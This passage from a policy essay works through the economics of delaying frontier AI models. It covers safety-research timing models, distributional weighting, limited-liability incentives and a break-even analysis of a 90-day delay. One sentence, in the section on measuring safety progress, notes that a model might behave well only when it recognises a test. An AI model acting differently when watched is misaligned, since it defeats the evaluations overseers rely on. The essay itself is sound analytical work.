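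The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard at or below 0.0492 for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan took the main inputs from judgments by the AI Futures Project, so the results show what those judgments imply and are not estimates from data. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

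Under one policy that keeps both promises, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half of the total needs only an eighth, and the company uses the rest for safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers receive no services until month 30, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years and 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

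The 8 percent figure is cautious because it assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest level at which both promises can be kept under this policy. In the main scenario, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk. If the regulator could be sure of the main scenario's productivity, a version of the policy with 7.5 months of initial safety research would leave an 8 percent risk and reduce customers' loss to 4.1 percent of five-year services.

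Gan does not reduce the value of services to account for the chance that nobody survives to use them. If customers get nothing after a catastrophe, full speed would deliver at most about 31 percent of its nominal five-year value, and the slower policy at least 80 percent. On these inputs, customers would be better off with the delay, even before counting the lives it saves. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent, the policy would still reduce services by 13 percent but would lower the risk by less than five percentage points, so the benefit to customers would no longer justify it on its own.

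The ceiling on the monthly hazard limits total risk less than it seems to. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The policy's total risk is much lower because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk would have to limit the sum of the monthly hazards.

### Why early months of delay are worth more

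A month of delay at the start protects everything that follows. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, m the monthly growth in safety knowledge, and w the hazard of running the current model for a month. If the company later follows the same path as before, a month of delay saves

mA − w

At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of delay reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A total hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent probability. The reduction shrinks as the company advances, because new knowledge has less remaining danger to reduce and the current model becomes more dangerous to run. After month 15.9, a further month of delay increases the risk.

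The same calculation can favour a later pause if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date. Gan tests a case in which research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. In that case, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2, which cuts the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at once. Either change alone barely affects the result. Waiting to pause can also mean breaking the ceiling before the pause begins, and later research cannot undo that.

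Bostrom favours a pause at the end partly because of the expected windfall, and partly because in the basic model a finished system endangers nobody until it is launched. In Gan's scenario, just running the final model for a month, with the safety knowledge available at full speed, carries about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's advice therefore suits a company that can study its strongest model safely, while other companies should delay earlier, when their models are still weak.

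### How fast research lowers the risk

Both models depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan's main scenario assumes that a month of research at the company's usual level cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, or 64 percent a year. Bostrom calls 10 percent a year moderate, and expects a rate close to Gan's, 70 percent, for only the first 3.6 months after general AI exists.

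Each model's recommendation depends on this difference. With an initial risk of 75 percent and Gan's rate, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of 3.4 years and a launch risk of 2.3 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 10 percent a year, the wait is 13 years and the launch risk is 19 percent. In Gan's model, no policy can keep both promises unless research at the usual level cuts the hazard by at least 45 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, even a company that put all its computing power into safety would need about 14 years, rather than the 30 months it has, to bring the final model under the ceiling.

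Gan derives the rate from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a system of outside safety reviews would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats those reviews as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to lower the risk that much. If the reviews lowered the risk only to 60 percent, the rate would be about 36 percent a year. By a rough recalculation, the company would then need at least 31 months to get under the same ceiling, and keeping both promises would be impossible.

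The initial risk is also uncertain. Häggström, who thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause extinction, acknowledges in a reply to a reader that the problem is too complicated for an exact calculation. An analyst who uses Bostrom's formula does not need an exact estimate of today's risk, because the risk at which to launch depends on the rate of progress and not on the starting risk, but someone still has to judge when the risk has fallen to that level.

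Companies can partly track the rate of progress, for example by measuring how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after researchers apply a new safety method. If failures fell by half in a year, that would be some evidence of fast progress, but only weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A model might learn to behave well only when it recognises a test, and the same method might not work on the next model.

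## Counting who gains and who bears the risk

A decision can pass a benefit-cost test and still leave millions of people worse off, because the winners rarely compensate the losers. A regulator who sees only the total net benefit of an AI release can't tell who gains and who loses.

| Group | What an early release means for them | How an ordinary American analysis counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff of AI companies | Higher profits and pay | In full |
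| Users | A better product sooner | In full, if someone measures consumer surplus |
| Displaced workers | Lost pay, often followed by a worse job | Largely cancelled by what employers save |
| Old and ill people | A better chance of living to receive new treatments | At the usual VSL, or less if the analyst counts years of life |
| Young people | The most years of life at risk | At the usual VSL, which ignores the extra years |
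| People in countries with no say | Some of the benefits and most of the deaths in a global catastrophe | Separately from the main total |
| Later generations | A richer world, a damaged one or none | Usually not at all |

The losses of displaced workers are easy to miss. If an employer replaces a worker with an AI system and saves $50,000 in pay, the worker's loss and the employer's gain cancel out, and economists call the $50,000 a transfer. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research organisation that studies inequality, objects to the Trump administration's similar treatment of food aid cuts in 2019. The administration's analysis of its proposal to restrict eligibility showed billions of dollars in cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the government.

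People of different ages also want different launch dates. In Bostrom's basic timing formula, with a 50 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year, the best wait is about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. The real gap is probably wider, because the formula assumes a constant death rate, which exaggerates a young person's chance of dying soon.

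### Weighting dollars by income

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) offered agencies this formula for distributional weights:

w = (y/yₘ)^−1.4

where y is the median income of the affected group and yₘ is the median income in the United States. A dollar counts 2.64 times for people with half the median income and 0.38 times for people with twice the median.

Suppose an AI release gains people with twice the median income $60 billion and costs workers with half the median income $30 billion. (The figures are invented.)

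Unweighted: $60 billion − $30 billion = $30 billion

Weighted: 0.38 × $60 billion − 2.64 × $30 billion = about −$56 billion

The release passes an ordinary benefit-cost test but fails a weighted one with an exponent of 1.4. The exponent measures relative risk aversion, and in this example net benefit becomes negative once the exponent exceeds 0.5. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0, based on evidence such as how people save and insure themselves, and the release fails throughout that range. But studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income implied an exponent between 0.3 and 0.8, and at 0.3 the release would still pass.

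The result also depends on who ends up with the $60 billion. Competition might force AI companies to pass some of it on as lower prices. If about $25 billion reached people with half the median income, the weighted total would rise to zero. Predicting who will end up with a gain is hard, and an analyst who assumes that its first recipients will keep it could easily get the sign of the weighted total wrong.

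Weights become very small for very rich people, who own much of the AI industry. If the median income is $75,000, a household making $1 million a year has a weight of less than 0.03, so a $60 billion gain to such households would count as only $1.6 billion. Acland recommends limiting weights to between 0.2 and 5, partly so that effects on the poorest people don't outweigh everyone else's, but admits that these limits are arbitrary. With them, the same gain counts as $12 billion. If the workers lost $3 billion, or $7.9 billion after weighting, the release would pass with the limits and fail without them.

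### Objections to the weights

Nine experts reviewed the draft circular for the government. One of them, Blomquist (2025), reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that eight wanted unweighted totals as the main analysis, while the ninth, Christina Romer, didn't address the point directly. Several accepted weighted totals as a supplement, but Viscusi would have deleted the section on weights.

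Joseph Aldy, another reviewer, worried that a weighted total would be a black box. A reader who saw only the −$56 billion couldn't tell whether the release hurt poor people badly or cost a lot overall.

Using weights can also favor an expensive way of helping people. In the example, a ban that cost people with the median income $75 billion would pass a weighted analysis, because it would spare the workers a loss that counts as $79 billion. Paying the workers $30 billion would be much cheaper. Better still, the government could allow the release, tax the winners and compensate the workers in full, and the winners would still come out ahead unless half of the tax were lost before it reached the workers. This is a good argument against weights when compensation is likely, but an agency that decides on an AI release usually can't impose such a tax, and the workers may get nothing.

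Viscusi adds that agencies already favour poorer people by using one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, the average VSL is 1.9 times the VSL for workers at the 10th percentile of income. Weighting deaths by income as well would value the life of someone with half the median income at $26.4 million and the life of someone with twice the median at $3.8 million. The final circular therefore told agencies not to weight reductions in the risk of death.

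The main defence of weighting is that an unweighted analysis is already biased, because willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. OMB also points out that every total uses weights, and the ordinary method sets them all to one. That answers the complaint that weights add a value judgment to a neutral calculation, but it doesn't show that 1.4 is the right exponent.

*Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, by Liscow and Sunstein, examines government spending. The case for weights is easier to make there because taxpayers provide the benefit, so poor recipients can gain without paying. But if an AI safety rule raises subscription prices, poor users may pay for protection they would not have bought.

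The weights lost their official status when the government withdrew the circular in 2025, but analysts can still use them. It seems best to show the gains and losses of each income group first, as both Romer and Viscusi wanted, and then use a weighted total to test the conclusion.

### Extra weight for people who are worse off

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers prioritarian weights, which count a benefit for more when the person who receives it has a worse life, even if the benefit is no larger. The 2023 formula, by contrast, reflects how an extra dollar does less for a rich person. Bostrom's example is a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi. A $100 bill might help that person as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person.

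Bostrom argues that this priority shortens the best delay. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if superintelligence kills everyone and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick may not live to see a safer launch. He gives no weighted numbers for this, but some can be calculated from his basic model. Suppose half of the population has 10 years left and half has 60, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year.

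| Whose years count double | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 4.2 years |
| People with 10 years left | 2.4 years |
| People with 60 years left | 6.8 years |

Priority can therefore shorten or lengthen the delay, depending on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had more than some young people will ever get. Bostrom compares four ways of judging this:

- If people with fewer years left are worse off, priority goes to the old and the delay gets shorter.
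- If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, priority shifts towards the young, which favours a longer delay.
- If people with shorter total lives are worse off, the delay gets shorter in rich countries, where people now around 80 can probably expect the shortest total lives. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the effect unclear.
- If dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, the delay gets significantly longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view.

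He rejects the second with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment, and there is only one dose. It seems right that the 10-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

His case against the full cup is weaker. He argues that extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people that age want another year, but it is little help in estimating how much they would value another thousand years.

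The effect of giving priority to the poor depends on whether the new medicine would reach them. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger. Suppose they have 40 years left, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the case in which Bostrom's best wait was 8.1 months. If the treatments reach them 20 years later than everyone else, the best wait rises only to about 10 months, because those who survive until then still gain a great deal. If they only ever gain 20 years of life, it rises to almost 11 years, as before. If they gain nothing, the launch only puts their lives at risk, so on this measure they should never want it, and giving them priority would be a reason to wait.

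### Counting Americans or everyone

Suppose a release adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that would kill one person in 1,000 in every country. The release would then cause an expected 340 deaths among Americans and 7,660 elsewhere. It would also bring $10 billion of benefits to Americans and $8 billion to everyone else. Assume that incomes abroad average a sixth of American incomes and that the VSL, $10 million in the United States, is proportional to income.

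| Who counts | Benefits | Expected loss of life | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $10 billion | $3.4 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Everyone, with VSLs adjusted for income | $18 billion | $16.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Everyone, at the American VSL | $18 billion | $80 billion | −$62 billion |

The first row is the main one under the 2003 rules, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) summarises them. Most of the peer reviewers who discussed the issue also wanted the main analysis to focus on Americans. Viscusi argues that many laws require agencies to benefit the nation, and that American policy should reflect what Americans want. He would still report worldwide benefits where relevant, as with climate change.

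Even an analysis limited to Americans should include how other countries respond. Kenneth Gillingham, the reviewer most favourable to worldwide counting, warned that a simple domestic estimate that omits these responses could be wrong about the United States itself. If American restraint persuaded two other governments to hold back equally dangerous systems, it would prevent $10.2 billion of American losses instead of $3.4 billion. The prevented losses would then slightly exceed the $10 billion of benefits, so holding the system back would be the better choice in the first row. Viscusi agrees that American benefits include such reciprocity and whatever Americans would pay to protect people abroad.

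The gap between the second and third rows comes entirely from valuing a foreign life at $1.7 million instead of $10 million. William Pizer, another reviewer, preferred to value effects abroad by what people there would pay, which produces the second row. Income weights can close the gap, but they can also overcorrect. With an exponent of 1, people with a sixth of American income get a weight of 6, which brings the value of their lives back to $10 million. With an exponent of 1.4, the weight is 12.3, and a foreign death counts for about twice as much as an American one. An analyst who thinks that all deaths matter equally should use one VSL for everyone, as agencies already do for rich and poor Americans.

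### Later generations as a group

Winter and colleagues asked OMB to include future generations in every distributional analysis, because those generations have no formal representation and will live with a regulation's costs the longest. They also wanted OMB to require agencies to consider long-run effects. In the final circular, OMB said only that it may be appropriate to count later generations when a rule could prevent a catastrophe.

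Income weights usually make later people's money count for less. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people 50 years from now will have 2.7 times the income, and a dollar they lose will have a weight of 0.25. The Ramsey formula already adjusts for this growth, so an analyst who uses it to discount future money should not also apply the weights across time.

Income weights cannot account for extinction, because people who never exist have no income. If an AI disaster leaves a poorer or more dangerous world, later generations bear losses that the analyst can list in the table. If it ends humanity, later generations lose nothing on the person-affecting view, while on other views most of the loss is theirs. Reporting their losses on a separate line lets readers see how much of the case for delay depends on them.

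### When one party gains and everyone shares the risk

Suppose a company worth $50 billion can develop a model at three speeds. A catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, but the company can lose only what it is worth. For now, assume that it keeps all the gains.

| Speed | Gain | Chance of catastrophe | Net benefit to the world | Net benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $10 billion | 0.1% | $9 billion | $9.95 billion |
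| Medium | $16 billion | 0.5% | $11 billion | $15.75 billion |
| Fast | $19 billion | 2% | −$1 billion | $18 billion |

The medium speed is best for the world, but the company prefers to go fast. OMB says more generally that limited liability gives the people it protects a reason to take excessive risks, and that regulation can restrain them. Lawsuits alone can't solve this problem here, because a court can't collect $1 trillion from a company worth $50 billion.

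More generally, a decision-maker that receives a share a of the gains and bears a share s of the losses will accept up to a/s dollars of expected loss to the world for each dollar the world gains. The company in the table keeps all the gains and bears 5 percent of the losses, so it will accept up to $20 of expected loss for each dollar of gain.

If users received four-fifths of the gains, the company would accept only $4 and would choose the medium speed. For ordinary harms such as a small data leak, a company's share of the losses may exceed its share of the gains, which makes it too cautious. In a catastrophe, its share of the losses is likely to be much smaller, so it will tend to take too much risk.

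The same formula applies to countries. If Americans received half of the gains from AI and suffered 4.25 percent of the deaths, as in the pandemic example, a government that counted only Americans would accept about $12 of expected worldwide loss for each dollar of worldwide gain. Adjusting the VSL for income lowers this figure to $2.40, but only because it gives foreign deaths less weight, which raises the American share of the losses to 21 percent.

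People who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason for care, though perhaps not enough. Suppose a launch has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. An executive with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $100 million would pay about $2 million to avoid that risk, but might accept it if their shares would gain $20 million. Someone with a VSL of $10 million would pay about $200,000 to avoid the same risk, and would gain only $1,000 from the launch.

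## Working an example: a 90-day delay of a frontier model

Suppose the US government is deciding whether to make a company hold back a new frontier model for 90 days while researchers work on its safety. An analyst can roughly estimate what users would lose, but nobody can say with much confidence how much the delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Break-even analysis suits this decision because the analyst only needs to judge whether the delay could cut the risk enough to justify its cost.

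### When agencies may use break-even analysis

For a measure that makes a disaster less likely, the calculation is one division:

Required cut in probability = C / L

where C is the cost of the measure and L is the loss if the disaster happens.

Under the restored 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies should do a break-even analysis when benefits or costs that they cannot quantify are likely to be important. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism because the chance of an attack is hard to estimate. But when a rule has yearly effects of $1 billion or more, agencies should also formally analyze the uncertainties. Delaying a frontier model could easily cost more than that, so an agency would need this analysis as well as the break-even figure.

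RAND researchers have applied the same logic to AI. *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, October 2025) considers what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their cost. Its scenarios are based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with losses from millions of dollars to billions or more (Jackson, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026). A second RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), uses break-even analysis to examine whether a large research programme could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

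Whether such a programme is worth its cost depends heavily on the disaster it is meant to prevent. A $10 billion programme would break even by preventing ten incidents that each cost $1 billion, by cutting the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, or by cutting the chance that every American dies by 1 in 340,000.

### What the 90 days cost

All the inputs in this example are invented. The new model would add $400 billion a year, at a steady rate, to the benefits Americans already get from AI, so a 90-day delay would cost about $100 billion. The $400 billion is a generous estimate because it is more than twice the yearly consumer surplus that surveys in 2026 found for all generative AI tools combined, although those surveys left out company profits and scientific discoveries.

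*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a recent case in which users worldwide lost access to two of the most capable American models for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. At the example's rate, losing one such model for 18 days would cost about $20 billion. A study of what users did in those weeks, such as switching to another model or putting off the work, would be better evidence of the cost than a hypothetical survey question.

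On the other side is the loss of 340 million American lives at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion. The delay therefore pays if it cuts the chance of extinction by

$100 billion / $3,400 trillion = about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000

For each American, this means paying $294 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 34,000. The VSL is meant for risk changes of about that size, though it leaves out people abroad and later generations.

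The case for the delay rests on evidence that it would reduce the risk. The break-even figure of 1 in 34,000 sounds easy to meet, but it is not such evidence, because it depends only on the cost of the delay and the size of the loss. A $100 billion programme to build swimming pools would have the same break-even figure.

### If a successful launch would soon end most deaths

Bostrom's models assume that superintelligence could cure most disease and ageing. If that is true of this model, and the delay postpones the cures by 90 days, about 750,000 Americans die who would otherwise have lived. At $10 million each, their deaths add $7.5 trillion to the cost:

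$7.6 trillion / $3,400 trillion = about 0.22 percentage points, or 1 in 450

This is 76 times the earlier requirement. The VSL now hardly affects the answer, because both sides of the comparison consist almost entirely of lives. The 750,000 deaths are 0.22 percent of 340 million people, so the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by roughly the share of the population that dies during the delay.

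Since few people are certain that a particular model would have this effect, the analyst can multiply the $7.5 trillion by the probability that it would.

| Chance that a launch would soon end most deaths | Required cut in extinction risk, in percentage points | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 1 in 880 |
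| 100% | 0.22 | 1 in 450 |

Even a 1 in 75 chance is enough to double the requirement, so dismissing the cures as speculative may be a serious mistake, just like dismissing extinction.

The delay might also postpone the cures by only a few weeks instead of 90 days, if clinical trials and drug factories limit the pace or if existing models can do much of the research in the meantime. And the cures might add years to each life instead of centuries. If each of the 750,000 people would have gained five years, and the analyst again values a year at $250,000, the required cut is 0.03 points, about ten times the figure without any cures but far below 0.22.

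### What would change the verdict

To reach a verdict, the analyst needs to estimate what the delay achieves. Suppose an immediate launch has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, and 90 days of safety work remove a tenth of that risk. The risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $340 billion, so the delay has a net benefit of $240 billion if it postpones no cures.

The one-tenth reduction in risk over 90 days is a guess, but it lies between the reductions implied by two rates from the models of safety research. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, which Bostrom calls moderate, it falls by 2.6 percent in 90 days, and the delay loses $12 billion. If it falls by 64 percent a year, as in Gan's main scenario, it falls by 22 percent in 90 days, and the delay gains about $650 billion.

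The next table changes one input at a time and gives the point at which the delay's benefits no longer exceed its costs. The last column is a judgment.

| Input | Starting value | Delay stops paying | Could the true value be there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit of the model | $400 billion | Above $1.4 trillion | Unlikely for one model, unless it brings major cures |
| VSL | $10 million | Below $2.9 million | No, official US figures are far higher |
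| Risk of extinction from an immediate launch | 0.1% | Below 0.03% | Yes |
| Share of that risk removed in 90 days | 10% | Below 2.9% | Yes |
| Chance that a rival causes the same catastrophe anyway | 0 | Above 71% | Yes |
| Other extinction risk added by the delay | 0 | Above 0.007 points | Yes |
| Chance that a launch would soon end most deaths | 0 | Above 3.2% | Yes, for a very advanced model |
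| Americans killed in the catastrophe | 340 million | Below 100 million | Yes |

The two inputs measured in dollars are unlikely to change the conclusion, but any of the others could. An analyst with a month to improve the estimate should therefore spend very little of it on the VSL.

Delay can still be justified when a rival launches its own model. If the rival would launch on the same date whatever the American government did, the danger from its model is part of the baseline, and the delay still reduces the danger from the American one. The benefit disappears only if the rival's model would cause the catastrophe that the delay had prevented, perhaps because both models have the same flaw or because whoever launches first takes control.

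The result also depends on whether Americans could use the rival's model during the 90 days. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rival's model brings the same danger, the benefit of the delay falls from $340 billion to $68 billion. If Americans can't use that model, the delay still costs $100 billion, which is more than the benefit. But if the rival's model would serve them just as well, the expected cost falls to $20 billion, and the benefit still exceeds it.

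Any company that considers itself the safest has a reason to race, as in Tan's model. A RAND model of the race by Abraham, Kavner and Moon suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until rivals have some way to coordinate. An analyst who expects a rival to wait should therefore cite an agreement, or at least some recent restraint.

The delay could also add danger by letting a less careful company take the lead, giving thieves more time to steal the model's weights, or leaving people exposed to threats the model would have helped stop. Suppose those other threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year, or about 0.025 percent over 90 days. If the model would remove more than 29 percent of that 90-day risk, the delay does more harm than good.

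If the safety work achieves nothing, the delay would still postpone any catastrophe by 90 days, which offsets part of the $100 billion loss. Ninety days of life for 340 million people are worth about $21 trillion at $250,000 per person per year, so avoiding a 0.1 percent chance of losing them is worth $21 billion. The net loss is then $79 billion.

This small correction becomes important when the launch risk is higher. Once the risk exceeds about 0.5 percent, the extra 90 days of life are worth more than the delay costs, even if researchers learn nothing. The same would be true of each further 90-day delay. At that level of risk, $400 billion a year would not justify launching the model, and the government should ask what would have to change before any launch.

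### Losses short of extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a RAND scientist argues that killing every human would not be easy for an AI. If that is right, smaller disasters matter more to the decision, and the same delay would have to reduce their risk by much more to be justified.

| Disaster | Loss | Required cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Every American dies | $3,400 trillion | 0.003 |
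| One American in ten dies | $340 trillion | 0.03 |
| One million Americans die | $10 trillion | 1 |
| Economic damage only | $1 trillion | 10 |

A delay may reduce several of these risks at once, and the analyst should add up the benefits. Suppose it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth $34 billion; the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.3 points, worth $30 billion; and the chance of $1 trillion in economic damage by 4 points, worth $40 billion. None of these benefits would justify the delay alone, but their total of $104 billion is just above the cost.

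The losses in the table are easier to estimate than the probabilities. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would give analysts better values for L. It would be much less help in estimating how far a delay reduces the chance of each disaster, because insurers would be pricing the damage from a scenario, not the effect of 90 days of research.

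Jackson is more concerned about frequent, smaller accidents. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and expects AI agents to make such systems even more complex. Each accident might fall far short of a national catastrophe, but their combined harm could offset much or even all of AI's value.

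If Jackson is right, testing a model for 90 days would miss many accidents, because they arise from the way companies connect it to everything else. He would put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents. If better preparation halved the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, a delay would have to cut its probability by 20 percentage points instead of 10 to break even. An analyst who compares a delay only with an immediate launch could easily miss a cheaper way to reduce the damage.

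### Comparing the requirement with forecasts of AI risk

Many people have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, more than 200 people spent four months forecasting risks such as this one in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some were relevant experts and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post about the results, gives both groups' forecasts. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

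| Forecast for AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate. If the superforecasters are right, preventing extinction before 2030 could not justify the delay, because even eliminating the risk would achieve only a thirtieth of the required reduction. If the experts are right, the delay would have to remove about 15 percent of the risk. AI has advanced so much since 2022 that neither estimate is a good guide to a model launched today.

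Compared with the forecasts for 2100, the required cut in risk seems trivial. A cut of 0.003 percentage points is less than 1 percent of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and only 0.1 percent of the experts' 3 percent. If a successful launch were certain to end most deaths, the delay would need to remove about 7 percent of the risk the experts forecast, but 59 percent of the risk the superforecasters forecast.

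But these forecasts cover every AI system that anyone builds before 2100, and delaying one model for 90 days might affect very little of that risk. Much of it may come from later models or other countries, and some may remain whatever researchers do. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction can therefore reasonably oppose the delay because they expect it to achieve nothing. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent may support the delay because testers have just found a serious flaw that engineers could fix in two months.

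A forecast with a fixed end date can also make a useless delay look useful. Suppose the experts' 3 percent is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Delaying all AI development by 90 days would push about 0.0095 percentage points of risk past the end of the century. That is three times the required cut, but humanity would still face the same danger 90 days later.

The level of risk still matters, since there has to be some danger for safety work to remove. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, without changing the dates at which new capabilities arrive. The policy lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, a cut of 24 points, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent, a cut of 11 points. In both cases it removes roughly half of the total hazard.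 By the same proportion, it would remove about half a point from a 1 percent risk. These results come from a simulation of a different policy, so they can't supply the figure for a 90-day delay.

There is much less research on what safety measures achieve than on how dangerous AI is. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and the experts were not very optimistic that these were feasible. In a survey designed for this kind of decision, each expert would estimate the probability of catastrophe if the company launches now and if it launches after 90 days of specified work. The difference between the two estimates is the number to compare with 1 in 34,000.

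### Faults to look for in someone else's analysis

- **The analyst values the new model against having no AI.** If users already have one that is nearly as good, so that the delay costs only $10 billion, the required cut falls to 1 in 340,000.
- **The analyst confuses 1 percent with one percentage point.** The post on the 2022 tournament calculates that cutting the superforecasters' AI extinction risk by 1 percent by 2100 is worth $10.5 billion to the US government, with a VSL of $7 million and a 3 percent discount rate. A cut of a whole percentage point would be worth about $2.8 trillion.
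- **The two sides cover different people.** Comparing the cost to Americans with deaths worldwide, at $10 million each, lowers the required cut to 1 in 800,000. An analyst who counts foreign deaths should also count what foreign users lose.
- **Only one side gets the longer lives.** If patients who die during the delay each lose 1,400 years, so does everyone killed by a launch that would otherwise have succeeded. Valuing the second group at an ordinary 40 years raises the required cut from 0.22 to almost 8 points.
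- **The benefits and the risks belong to different models.** A system that could end most deaths within a few years would probably also be powerful enough to do enormous harm. An analysis that combines those cures with the risks of an ordinary chatbot is too favourable to launching, and one that combines the benefits of a chatbot with the risks of superintelligence is too favourable to delay.
- **The analyst considers only one length of delay.** Suppose 90 days cut the risk by 0.01 points, but the first 30 days achieve 0.009 of that. The other 60 days cost $67 billion and bring a benefit of $34 billion, so the government should stop after 30.
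- **Nobody has decided what happens on day 91.** If the company will launch whatever the testers find, the tests can reduce the risk only through flaws that engineers manage to fix in time. The analyst should ask which results would lead to a longer delay, and who would have the power to order it.
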